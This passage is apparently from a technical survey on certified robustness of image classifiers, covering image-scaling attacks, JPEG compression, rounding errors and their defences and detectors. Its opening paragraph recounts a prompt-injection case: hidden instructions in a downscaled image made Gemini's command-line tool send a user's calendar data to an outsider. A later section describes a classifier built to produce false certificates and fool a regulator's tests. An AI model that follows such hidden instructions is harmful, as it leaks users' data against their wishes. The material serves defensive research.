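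In August 2020, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said that nobody had yet reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). Five years later, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* described images with hidden instructions that became legible only after shrinking. These images made Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an outsider, and similar ones worked on Google Assistant and other deployed products. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions instead of shrinking images, showing users the image the model receives, and asking for confirmation before any sensitive action.

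### How far outside the certified radius?

If the software shrinks an 896 × 896 pixel upload to 224 × 224, then k = 4. An attacker might want the small picture to differ from the one the unaltered upload would produce by 0.3 per value (root mean square), a plausible gap between unrelated photographs. The small picture has 150,528 values, so the L2 distance at the model input is 0.3 × √150,528, or about 116.

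To achieve this, the full-size change Δ must have length at least 116/‖W‖, because ‖WΔ‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖Δ‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W.

| Shrinking from 896 to 224 | Pixels to change | Least L2 change at full size | Per value (root mean square) | R = 3.81 carried back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one pixel per block | 1 in 16 | 116 | 0.075 | 3.8 |
| Bilinear with four pixels | 4 in 16 | 233 | 0.15 | 7.6 |
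| Average each block | all | 466 | 0.30 | 15.2 |

With pixel skipping, the attacker repaints only one pixel in sixteen. With averaging, the photograph has to change by as much per value as the small picture does, so hiding the second picture is no easier than painting it openly over the first. Quiring and colleagues counted an attack as failed when the difference exceeded about 0.18 per value (15 decibels), and called images a strong match when it was below about 0.056 (25 decibels). Under pixel skipping, a difference of 0.3 in the small picture becomes 0.3/k at full size, which is below 0.056 when k exceeds 5.3. This fits what the 36 participants saw.

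The last column converts 3.81, the largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes, to the scale of the image before resizing. The attack's change is about thirty times larger than this radius under every method, because the radius and the smallest change the attack needs grow by the same factor. The attack therefore does not refute any certificate, but certificates do not protect against it either. The error occurs when the software replaces the picture that people see with, for example, a clear picture of a wolf. The classifier then correctly answers "wolf", and the certification routine may well give that answer a large, valid radius.

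### Small perturbations through the same gap

An attacker can also exploit resizing to make small changes instead of replacing the whole picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* used the pixels that resizing ignores to make ordinary adversarial examples harder to see, with changes that can be as small as a certified radius. The attacker could see only the returned labels, and the system shrank images with OpenCV's bilinear method. The standard label-only attack tries random changes to estimate which direction leads to a new label. The paper drew these changes at the model's input size and projected them back to full size to concentrate the search on the pixels that the resize reads.

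The attacked network judges whether the mouth in a portrait is slightly open. The L2 norm of each change was divided by the scaling factor so that changes to images of different sizes could be compared fairly.

| Size of the attacked image | Median L2 change after 20,000 queries, divided by k | Success within 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224, no resize | 3.58 | 18.3 |
| 672 × 672 (k = 3) | 1.17 | 86.2 |
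| 1,120 × 1,120 (k = 5) | 0.70 | 100.0 |

Undoing the division by k gives L2 changes of 3.58, 3.51 and 3.50, so the attacker needed practically the same change at every size. The theory predicts this for a resize with ‖W‖ = 1, which applies here because this bilinear method keeps one pixel per block at odd factors such as three and five. A certified radius would also carry back to the original image unchanged. But at 1,120 × 1,120 the same L2 change is made in a picture with 25 times as many pixels as the resized one, where it is much less conspicuous. If the system had averaged blocks instead, the required change would have grown with k, and the attacker would have lost this advantage.

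The method also worked against Tencent's commercial service. With 3,000 queries per image, 51.7% of its attacks succeeded within the limit of 2.0, compared with 21.8% for the standard attack on small images. Running the standard attack on full-size images helped little. In the ImageNet tests, where the same system shrank pictures threefold, switching to full-size images reduced the median change after 20,000 queries from 0.94 to 0.82, while the version that accounted for the resize reduced it to 0.28.

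### Resizing methods and filters that resist

The simplest defence is to use a scaling method that reads every pixel. Area scaling does this by averaging each block of pixels with equal weights. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against it, one that spreads small changes over each block and another that changes as few pixels as possible. Both always delivered the target picture to the network, but the changes were always visible, with average differences of roughly 0.37 and 0.46 per value. Even when the attacker chose the 100 best-matching pairs of pictures, the target picture remained visible in the altered image in every case.

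Anti-aliasing, which blurs the photograph as it shrinks, has much the same effect. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, hid 299 × 299 pictures in 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels and classified them with Inception v3, which takes 299 × 299 inputs.

| Label that the network gives (%) | The visible picture | The hidden picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 86.9 | 0.2 |
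| Attacked | 0.2 | 86.6 |
| Unaltered, anti-aliasing on | 85.0 | 0.2 |
| Attacked, anti-aliasing on | 82.1 | 0.3 |

This lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about two percentage points. Lohn also fed the attacked pictures to a second network, VGG16, which shrinks its inputs to 224 × 224. VGG16 never recognized the hidden picture, because the attack works at only one target size, but stray pixels from the hidden picture reduced its accuracy on the visible one from 71.3% to 34.3%.

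Whether a system has this protection depends on the library, the function and often a single setting. In 2019 and 2020, Quiring and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods of OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 used windows of fixed width, so they skipped pixels once k exceeded the window width. In Pillow 6.0, only the nearest-neighbour method had a fixed window. Pillow used that method by default, but PyTorch's default when calling Pillow was the safer bilinear method. Lohn lists TensorFlow and OpenCV as vulnerable by default at that time, and scikit-image as protected unless the user switches anti-aliasing off.

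Defaults change between versions, so an operator is better off testing the installed software than trusting a list. Lohn's test takes a few lines of code. It shrinks images that are black except for one lit pixel, moves that pixel around and records its effect on a chosen output pixel. When a 100 × 100 image shrank to 5 × 5 without anti-aliasing, only four source pixels had any effect, each with a weight of a quarter. Repeating the test for every output pixel gives the whole matrix W and therefore ‖W‖. In Lohn's example ‖W‖ is 1/2, whereas averaging would give 1/20 and a certified radius ten times as large.

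For operators who cannot change the resizing method without retraining the network, Quiring and colleagues propose a filter that runs before the resize and repairs only the pixels that the resize will read. One version replaces each of these pixels with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding any others that the resize reads. The other version uses a randomly chosen surrounding pixel, which is faster but noisier. Both stopped every attack image in the test. The median filter also restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attack images and changed about 1% of predictions on unaltered photographs. The random filter restored between 88% and 98%, depending on the library and resizing method.

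An attacker who knows about the median filter also has to change the surrounding pixels. To force a dark median to a bright value, about half the pixels in the window must change, and visible traces appeared when only 20% were changed. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that this reasoning depends on the attacker wanting a completely different picture. An adversarial perturbation only has to move the median slightly, and few pixels have values between the old and new medians, so few need to change.

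On ImageNet, with 20,000 queries and the resize shrinking pictures threefold, the scaled changes came out as follows.

| What the attacker faces | Median L2 change divided by k | Success within 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone, no resize | 0.94 | 53.0 |
| Resize without a defence | 0.28 | 90.0 |
| Resize behind the median filter | 0.68 | 67.0 |

The median filter removed much of the attacker's advantage, and the random filter removed all of it, even in tests that gave the attacker full access to the network. The researchers' explanation is that, averaged over its random choices, the random filter followed by the resize is the same as block averaging, which gives no pixel extra weight for an attacker to exploit. They advise operators to adopt a resizing method that is safe by design instead of adding a filter to an unsafe one. Speed is a weak reason to do otherwise. Quiring and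 colleagues found area scaling and both filters much slower than copying single pixels, but the filters took only about a tenth as long as one run of the VGG19 network.

An adversarial example that would fool the network at 224 × 224 can still fool it through a safe resize, because safe resizing does not make the network itself robust. Averaging only forces the attacker to change the source image more than a vulnerable resize would require.

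### Detecting an attack

An operator may also want to detect attempted attacks, for instance when checking a collection of training images. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) proposes three tests. The first shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original, since a hidden picture would make the two look different. The second applies a filter that keeps the darkest pixel of each neighbourhood, which tends to expose the hidden picture. The third looks for several bright peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which appear because the altered pixels form a regular grid. Together, the tests were 99.9% accurate when the researchers knew the attack method and 99.8% accurate when they did not, and they took less than 0.2 seconds per image on an ordinary PC.

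*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) tried the individual tests on more libraries and resizing methods, and they did less well. Counting peaks was no better than chance, because ordinary photographs can also have several peaks. The darkest-pixel filter was right 65% or 85% of the time, depending on how the program compared the images. Shrinking and enlarging held up best, at 98.5% with a plain pixel-by-pixel comparison.

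The newer study adds tests that use what the defender knows. One uses the target size, which the operator chose, to calculate where in the spectrum an attack must leave its peaks, and checks only those places. It classified every image correctly. Another test repairs the suspect pixels with the median filter and measures how much the picture changed. It was right 99.8% of the time.

All these figures are for attacks that replace the whole image. When the attack only added a small black square, 225 pixels out of 50,176 in the shrunken image, the best test fell to 89.8%, and most of the others, including all three from Decamouflage, did no better than chance. The adversarial perturbations in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* were also too faint for the Decamouflage tests to detect.

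Attackers can also adapt to the spectrum test. When the researchers added false peaks to the spectrum, the test's previously perfect accuracy fell to 50%, while 98% of the altered images still produced the attacker's intended label. They argue that comparing pixels directly should be harder to evade, because enlarging uses every pixel of the small picture and so cannot conceal what shrinking has revealed. This argument does not extend to every summary of the pixels. Quiring and Rieck had already defeated an earlier detector that compared only brightness histograms, by giving the hidden picture the same histogram as the visible one. The 2023 study recommends running spectrum and pixel tests together, alongside a safe resize, since a detector can help trace an attacker but does not repair the image.

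## JPEG and other lossy compression

The R/L rule gives a radius for the image before resizing but not before JPEG compression, because JPEG rounds values and its output jumps whenever a value crosses a rounding threshold. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) notes that almost every social network compresses pictures with JPEG, so the problem is common.

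When someone uploads a JPEG file, the operator can decode it, treat the decoded pixels as the submitted image and certify those. Certification becomes difficult if the platform compresses those pixels again, at its own setting, before they reach the classifier.

### How JPEG works

Si and Lyu (2025), in *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points*, describe the usual procedure.

1. The encoder converts each pixel from red, green and blue to one brightness value, the luminance, and two colour values, the chroma.
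2. It halves the width and height of the two chroma channels.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and applies a cosine transform to each block. This turns 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each of which measures how strongly one pattern of stripes or checks appears in the block. The first coefficient measures the average.
4. It divides each coefficient by an entry in an 8 × 8 quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number.
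5. It stores the whole numbers with a lossless code.

The decoder multiplies each stored whole number by its entry in the quantization table and reverses the transform. It then rounds the values and clips them to the range 0 to 255, enlarges the chroma channels and converts the picture back to red, green and blue.

The JPEG standard offers one quantization table for luminance and another for chroma (Qi, Chamain and Ding, 2023, *End-to-End Optimization of JPEG-Based Deep Learning Process for Image Classification*). The entries in the luminance table range from 10 to 121, and the largest apply to fine patterns, which people barely notice. Encoders usually scale both tables with a quality setting. Quality 50 leaves the tables unchanged, and quality 100 reduces every entry to 1. The same quality setting can produce different tables in different software, according to *CAS-CNN* (2016).

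Every JPEG step except rounding has a finite Lipschitz constant. The colour conversion is linear, and the cosine transform is orthonormal, so it preserves L2 distances. Averaging each 2 × 2 square of chroma values and later copying the average back has a constant of 1. Some encoders instead keep one chroma value in four, as in the version that *JDEC* (Han, Im and colleagues, 2024) describes. Copying that value back to all four positions can double the L2 norm of a change.

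### One pixel, one level

For a grey block, the encoder first subtracts 128 from every value. The first coefficient is then eight times the average of the shifted values, and its quantization table entry at quality 50 is 16.

Suppose 63 pixels have the value 129 and one has the value 128. The first coefficient is 63/8 = 7.875. Divided by 16, this is 0.49, which rounds to 0. The other coefficients also round to 0, so every decoded pixel is 128. Raising the one different pixel to 129 makes the coefficient 8 and the quotient 0.5, which the encoder rounds up to 1. The decoder turns this back into 16, which makes every pixel 130. A one-level change to one pixel has therefore moved all 64 decoded pixels by two levels, increasing the L2 distance between the blocks from 1 level to 16.

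If pixel values can be fractional, JPEG has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the ratio of output distance to input distance can be arbitrarily large. For example, two uniform 8×8 blocks with values 128.9999 and 129.0001 are 0.0016 levels apart in L2, but their decoded versions are 16 levels apart, which is 10,000 times as far. Halving the gap around 129 doubles this ratio.

JPEG's output changes only when a coefficient crosses a threshold, so every image not exactly on a threshold has a tiny ball around it in which the output is constant. A 224 × 224 grey image has 784 blocks, and each block's first coefficient lies at most 8 levels from a threshold. The ball's radius is at most the smallest of these distances, which is typically about 0.01 levels, or 0.00004 on the 0–1 scale, if the distances are spread evenly.

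An attacker can trigger many jumps at once. At quality 50, the thresholds for a block's average are two levels apart, so about half of the 784 blocks have an average within half a level of a threshold. Pushing such a block across its threshold takes 16 one-level pixel changes on average. Doing this for 392 blocks takes 6,272 changes, with an L2 length of 0.31. Compression turns these changes into a two-level shift across 25,088 pixels, with an L2 length of about 1.24. An attacker who stays within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the submitted image can therefore move the model input by more than 1, using only one of the 64 coefficients in each block.

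### How far re-encoding moves an image

Without an attacker, an operator may still want to know whether ordinary re-encoding stays within a certified radius. Engineers measure compression loss by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. On the 0–1 scale it equals −20 log₁₀ of the root-mean-square change, so an image with d values moves by

√d · 10^(−PSNR/20).

At 35 decibels the typical change is 0.018 per value, or 4.5 levels. This gives an L2 distance of 6.9 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 1.0 for a 32 × 32 one.

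Han and colleagues measured the PSNR of colour JPEG on LIVE-1, a standard set of test photographs. Endo, Tanaka and Okutomi (2020) measured it on CIFAR-10 in *Classifying degraded images over various levels of degradation*. The distances below are calculated from their averages.

| JPEG quality | LIVE-1 PSNR (dB) | L2 distance at 224 × 224 × 3 | CIFAR-10 PSNR (dB) | L2 distance at 32 × 32 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
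| 40 | 30.3 | 11.9 | – | – |
| 50 | – | – | 28.3 | 2.1 |
| 70 | – | – | 29.8 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 34.2 | 7.5 | – | – |
| 90 | 36.9 | 5.6 | 33.7 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 39.3 | 4.2 | – | – |
| 100 | 43.1 | 2.7 | – | – |

All of these distances exceed 1. At quality 95, the default in OpenCV, JPEG compression moves a full-size image by 4.2, which is more than the maximum of 3.81 that smoothing can certify with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes. A certificate for one copy therefore usually does not cover the other, even when nobody has attacked the image.

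At quality 100, most of the loss probably comes from the chroma channels. With table entries of 1, rounding changes a grey image by about 0.3 levels per pixel, whereas 43.1 decibels corresponds to 1.8 levels. The loss can be much larger in pictures with sharp colour edges. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compressed a synthetic colour image with OpenCV and got 26.7 decibels at quality 100, equivalent to a distance of 18 at 224 × 224. An operator who can configure the encoder should therefore keep the colour at full resolution as well as raise the quality.

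Images change less under re-encoding if they have already been through the same encoder. Si and Lyu prove that repeatedly compressing a greyscale image with the same quantization table produces, after finitely many rounds, an image that no longer changes. In each round, the encoder rounds the coefficients to the nearest values the table allows, and the decoder rounds the pixels to the nearest whole levels. Neither step can increase the gap between the two sets of values, and the gap can take only finitely many sizes, so it eventually stops shrinking. Si and Lyu use these stable images to detect tampering, since an altered block usually changes again under re-encoding. A different quality setting or a crop that shifts the block grid restarts the process. Small differences between inputs can still cause jumps in the output, because two nearly identical images can settle on different results.

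Compression leaves most predicted labels unchanged. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compressed ImageNet images at quality 25, which moves them a distance of about 13. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 66.3% for a ResNet-50 and from 80.0% to 70.7% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. The networks kept most of their accuracy at distances many times larger than any certified radius because compression errors are not chosen to cause a wrong label.

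### A fallback bound

JPEG has no Lipschitz constant, but there is a limit to how far it can move an image. Call that limit Δ. If J(x) is the image after compression and decoding, the triangle inequality gives

‖J(x′) − J(x)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + 2Δ.

A radius R after compression then guarantees a radius of R − 2Δ before it, provided that this is positive.

For a grey image, Δ can be calculated from the quantisation table. Rounding moves each coefficient by at most half its table entry, and the cosine transform preserves distances, so one block can move by at most half the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the standard luminance table at quality 50, that is 268 levels, or 1.05 on the 0–1 scale. A 224 × 224 image has 784 blocks, so Δ is √784 = 28 times as large, about 29.4. The bound subtracts twice this, about 59, from a radius that is at most 3.81. In a colour image, a luminance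 error appears in all three channels, which increases Δ by a factor of √3 to about 51.

The operator can measure how far JPEG compression moves the uploaded image, ‖J(x) − x‖, and use that distance in place of one of the two Δs. This helps a little, but the other Δ has to stay because it covers an altered image that the operator has never seen, and 29 alone is already far too large.

The bound gives a positive radius for grey images at quality 100, where every quantization table entry is 1 and Δ is 0.44. A radius of 1.91 after compression then becomes 1.91 − 2Δ = 1.03 before it. Rounding the decoded pixels to whole levels subtracts another 0.88, which leaves 0.15. For colour images, 2Δ is about 3.3, larger than the radius of 1.91, even before that final rounding and with chroma at full resolution.

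### Adding the noise before compression

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem if the system adds noise first and then compresses each noisy copy, because JPEG is then part of the base classifier.

The certifying program needs the pixels as they were before compression. If the platform compresses every upload on arrival and discards the original, a certificate computed by adding noise later covers only the compressed copy. If engineers control the order, it is easier to classify the decoded upload directly and compress only the copy that goes into storage. Compressing the noisy copies makes sense when images must be compressed before classification, for instance because the network performs well only on compressed images.

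A network trained on such copies would probably lose little accuracy at the usual noise levels, because JPEG's rounding adds little to the noise. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels in every pixel and, because the cosine transform is orthonormal, in every coefficient. Rounding to steps of size q adds a variance of roughly q²/12. For a grey image at quality 50, this averages 375 across the quantisation table, compared with 4,064 for the noise, so the total standard deviation rises from 64 to about 67 levels. In a colour image, averaging the chroma channels removes about two fifths of the noise energy, along with some real colour detail.

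Training matters far more. Endo and colleagues measured its effect for noise and JPEG separately. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of 41 to 50 levels, a network trained on clean images classified 10.1% correctly, no better than guessing, while one trained on noisy images classified 78.5% correctly. For JPEG qualities from 41 to 60, training on compressed images raised accuracy from 76.3% to 85.7%. Noise followed by JPEG degrades images differently from either alone, so a network would need training on that combination.

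A system that denoises with a pretrained diffusion model would do better to apply JPEG after denoising, because the model is trained on plain Gaussian noise and JPEG would distort that noise. The system would add noise, denoise, compress and then classify, and the theorem covers this order too. JPEG would then act on a nearly clean picture, so it should reduce accuracy about as much as it does for an ordinary network.

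Nobody appears to have published a certificate for a pipeline that includes JPEG. *Lossy Compression of Noisy Data for Private and Data-Efficient Learning* (2022) adds noise and then compresses, which is the order the theorem requires, but it explicitly offers no theoretical guarantee of robustness.

The closest existing certificate covers a simpler kind of rounding than JPEG's. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) studies a defence that rounds each pixel to one of a few values. The certification method lists every rounded image an attacker could produce and checks the label of each. The list is short on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because almost every pixel is close to pure black or pure white and therefore far from a rounding threshold. The method certified 96.43% of test images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, compared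 with 94.18% for the best earlier method. The same approach would fail for JPEG on photographs because there would be too many outputs to check. In the example above, an attacker could push any combination of the 392 blocks across a threshold, giving 2³⁹², or about 10¹¹⁸, possible outputs.

### JPEG as a defence

Researchers first studied JPEG as a defense because it seemed to protect classifiers from adversarial changes. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) argued that networks learn from JPEG images, that adversarial changes push an image away from what JPEG can produce, and that compressing it again might push it back. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value once, by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the network's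 loss.

An attack that changed each pixel value by one level cut accuracy from 58% to 23%, and JPEG compression at quality 75 brought it back to 48%. At ten levels, compression raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%. To test whether any disturbance of the same size would restore accuracy, Dziugaite and colleagues shuffled JPEG's changes among the pixels and added the result to the attacked image, but accuracy fell to 7%. JPEG had typically changed the image several times as much as the attack had, and it restored the label because of the direction of that change.

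The attacker in this experiment ignored the compression. So did the attackers in much of the early work, including *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), which proposed JPEG as a standard step before classification. Attackers who do account for it face one technical obstacle. Strong attacks follow the gradient, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the search gets no direction. Shin and Song removed the obstacle in 2017 by replacing the rounding with a smooth imitation,

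round(z) + (z − round(z))³,

as *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) explains. The imitation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125 and has a usable gradient. With it, Shin and Song produced adversarial images that survive JPEG.

An attacker also needs to know the compression setting, which platforms reveal in the images they serve. The method in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* reads the quantization table from the header of a picture downloaded from the network. Recent tests include such attackers. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), some test images are optimized to survive JPEG at qualities down to 10, and each defence is scored on the attack most effective against it.

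### Learned codecs

Newer work replaces JPEG with neural networks trained to compress images. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several of these networks, alongside JPEG, as defences on ImageNet and attacked them unusually thoroughly. They mostly used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps while keeping every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. Some attacks used the codec's true gradient, while others ran the real codec forwards but took the gradient from a second network trained to imitate it.

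| Codec in front of a ResNet-50 | Accuracy without attack (%) | 8/255, attacker ignores the codec | 8/255, best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 0.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 0.02 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 5.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 21.2 |

JPEG looks like an effective defence in the third column but is ineffective in the fourth. A longer attack of 400 steps reduced accuracy to 1.4% with much smaller changes, of two levels per value. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by two levels has an L2 length of about 3.0, less than the 7.5 by which JPEG at quality 80 typically changes a photograph.

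Hyperprior can look robust if it is tested only with an attack through its true gradient. That attack left accuracy at 78.7%, the same as without an attack. It did about equally well when the researchers replaced the gradient with random numbers, so the gradient had carried no useful information. An attack using the imitation network reduced accuracy to 0.02%.

Codecs trained to produce realistic pictures gave the best results. They fill in plausible texture where compression has discarded it. CRDR has an adjustable realism setting, and raising it improved both accuracy and resistance to attack. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes these codecs genuinely harder to attack, because the added detail keeps pictures close to the kind of images the classifier was trained on and obscures the attacker's changes.

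The comparison between the two CRDR settings supports them, but the absolute level of protection is less certain. The 21.2% comes from ten-step attacks. On a sample of 5,000 images, high-realism CRDR kept 24.4% after ten steps at 8/255, 10.9% after 50 and 6.5% after 400. The figure was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, so a longer or better attack might well lower it further. Placing the codec in front of eleven leading adversarially trained networks, which were already robust, reduced accuracy every time.

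Learned codecs also give attackers a new target. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) studies the first compression standard based entirely on neural networks. Its attacks search for a small change to an image that makes the decoded version as different as possible, or that makes the compressed file larger. The first kind of attack searches for the directions in which the codec stretches distances most, and a Lipschitz constant would have to bound this stretching.

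### Attacks after compression

Evans and colleagues study an attacker who, unlike those discussed so far, alters the image after compression, for instance by changing stored copies. The platform compresses x to J(x), the attacker adds a change η, and the network classifies J(x) + η. Evans and colleagues argue that compression makes this attack stronger because it moves images closer to the boundary between labels. To test this, they took 100 correctly classified images and sampled a flat grid of points around each, with one axis along the gradient. When they compressed the points more strongly, fewer kept the right label and the average margin shrank.

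In the paper's ImageNet results, PGD left a ResNet-50 with 9.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 1.0% on compressed ones. The text describes the attack budgets as identical, but the paper's default settings allow 2/255 per value and five steps on ordinary pictures, and 0.02 (about 5/255) and ten steps on compressed ones. If these defaults applied, the attack on compressed pictures would be expected to do better regardless of compression, because it had a larger budget and more steps.

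A table for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, gives both attacks the same budget. The network is a ResNet-18.

| Largest change per value | FGSM: accuracy (%) | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1 | 38.2 | 28.5 | 22.1 |
| 0.04 | 22.8 | 19.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.06 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

Compression still helps the attacker here, by four to six points at the smallest budget. The gap narrows as the budget grows, although the paper states that it widens. Another table in the same paper shows the opposite effect, where plain PGD reduces this network's accuracy to 0.01% and PGD after JPEG reduces it only to 4.7%.

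Compression also lowers accuracy without any attack, which could account for much of the difference. On CIFAR-100, Endo and colleagues' clean-trained network averaged 58.2% accuracy at qualities from 81 to 100 and 46.5% at qualities from 41 to 60, a loss of nearly 12 points. In tests by Evans and colleagues at quality 55, six adversarially trained networks lost 4 to 8 points more to PGD when JPEG came first. The comparison does not include accuracy on unattacked compressed images, so it cannot separate the two effects either.

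A more basic problem is that the paper's Proposition 1 states its inequality backwards. It assumes that compression has a local Lipschitz constant L_C and the network a constant L_f, and concludes that the distance to the nearest label change is at most m/(L_f·L_C), where m is the margin after compression. Lipschitz continuity implies that the distance is at least that large, up to a factor such as √2. The stated version cannot be right, because any number above a valid Lipschitz constant is also valid, so choosing ever larger constants would imply that every network changes its label arbitrarily close to every image. The assumption also fails for JPEG at its thresholds, and between them L_C is zero, so the formula gives no limit.

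This attacker is easier to certify against than one who alters the upload. The change η acts directly on the model input, so a radius that the operator computes around J(x) already covers it, regardless of JPEG's jumps. If compression brings an image closer to a boundary, the certified radius may be smaller, but it is still valid.

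## Rounding errors and random number generators

The proofs behind certified radii treat pixel values, noise and class scores as exact real numbers, but computers round all three. Researchers have found false certificates caused by rounding in ordinary trained models, though the overestimates are tiny. Someone can produce large false radii by building a model to exploit rounding or by tampering with the random numbers that smoothing uses.

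### Saving a resized image in 8 bits

Resizing produces fractional pixel values, and software that saves the result as an 8-bit image rounds each one to the nearest whole level from 0 to 255. The rounding error is spread roughly evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 levels, so its root mean square is 1/√12, or 0.29 levels. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values scaled to between 0 and 1, the L2 distance is √150,528 × 0.29/255, or about 0.44. If every value moved by half a level, the distance would be 0.76.

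Saving the image once moves it almost as far as a certified radius of 0.5 allows. Rounding also amplifies small changes. About 10% of the unrounded values lie within 0.05 levels of the point where they would round the other way. Pushing each of those values just past that point changes the unrounded image by about 0.014 but the saved image by 0.48.

An operator can use the same bound as for JPEG to convert a radius for the saved image into one for the unrounded image. They subtract both the rounding distance they measured, typically 0.44, and the largest possible rounding distance, 0.76, to account for an altered image they have never seen. The radius for the saved image must therefore exceed about 1.20 to guarantee anything before rounding.

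Rounding does not change an image that already consists of whole levels, such as a CIFAR-10 picture at its original size, so none of this applies to it. The loss occurs when a system computes fractional values and stores them in 8 bits again.

### How floating-point addition loses digits

Classifier code usually works with floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation in base two. A single-precision number has 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart. This gap doubles at each power of two, so adding a small number to a large one discards the small number's finest digits.

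*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) illustrates the effect of rounding with a toy eight-bit format, in which 6.5 + 4.5 and 6.5 + 4.75 both give 11. The format can store 2.125, but no number added to 6.5 produces it, because adding −4.5 gives 2 and adding the next number up, −4.25, gives 2.25. A noisy pixel's exact value can therefore rule out some original values.

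### A false certificate from one line of code

Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this. It takes a single number x and uses a constant a = 210/255, about 0.82. It subtracts a from x, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would always return class 1. In floating point, when x is a plus noise, rounding has already removed the digits that adding a back would remove, so x passes the test. When x is 0 plus noise, it often has finer digits that the test rounds off, so it passes only 46% of the time.

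With σ = 0.5, the base classifier assigned class 1 to all 100,000 noisy copies of *a*. A simple confidence bound certified a radius of 1.26, and the usual Clopper–Pearson bound would certify 1.9. But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the point 0, which is 0.82 from *a*.

Voráček and Hein used the same trick on images by applying the test to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture at once, with a stored picture in place of *a*. With σ = 1, the stored picture gets a radius of 3.81, the maximum for 100,000 votes. Raising 512 randomly chosen values by one level, an L2 change of less than 0.09, reduced the share of copies that passed the test to 20% or less for every picture in the test set.

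They then built a classifier that stores 1,000 test pictures with their labels, after merging the ten classes into two. If a noisy image passes the test for a stored picture, the classifier returns that picture's label. Otherwise it uses only the first colour value, returning one class if it is high and the other if it is low. Smoothing certified all 1,000 pictures at a radius of 3, yet each has a neighbour within a distance of 1 that gets the other label, so every certificate is false. The change that flips the label moves the first value by 240 levels and every other value by one level. The researchers considered 100 noisy copies per picture enough for this demonstration, since the full 100,000 would take about a day on a 64-core machine.

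This classifier can be built from ordinary linear layers and ReLUs, so its architecture would not distinguish it from a normal network. A company that knew a regulator's test images could use it near those images and a normal network everywhere else. Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the standard and sound radii in the ordinary networks they tested.

### Why the smoothing theorem fails here

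The theorem relies on the fact that, in exact arithmetic, any noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of its neighbour, with a slightly different probability. The votes at the first image therefore limit what the votes at the second can be. In floating point, many noisy copies of one image cannot be produced by adding noise to the other.

For a single value, the loss of overlap is small. With σ = 1, Voráček and Hein could always find, for a value of at least five levels, another value at most two levels away such that less than 99% of the first value's noisy copies could also come from the second. If two CIFAR-10 images differ in this way in half of their 3,072 values, the probability that a noisy copy of one could also come from the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 0.0000002. Even among 100,000 copies, the chance that any could come from both images is only about 2%. The votes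 at one image therefore provide almost no information about the other, unless the network ignores the last digits.

A partial fix is to round each noisy copy to a coarse grid before classifying it, which removes the last digits. The researchers roughly estimate that with a grid spacing of about 0.01, floating-point error could still change the rounded result for 0.3% of CIFAR-10 copies and 14% of ImageNet copies. The operator could count those copies as votes against the top class. Even then, the Gaussian noise would not follow the exact distribution that the theorem assumes, because the software that generates it also uses floating-point arithmetic.

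### Sampling the rounded noise directly

The repair that Voráček and Hein propose never adds floating-point noise to an image. Rounding after the noise is harmless in exact arithmetic, because it counts as part of the base classifier. Each noisy, rounded value is then a whole number with a known probability. For a pixel at level u, with σ measured in levels, the probability of getting the whole number a is

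Φ((a + ½ − u)/σ) − Φ((a − ½ − u)/σ).

The program can draw from this distribution using whole numbers only:

1. Before certifying anything, compute the cumulative probabilities with high-precision software and store them as thresholds between 0 and 2⁶⁴.
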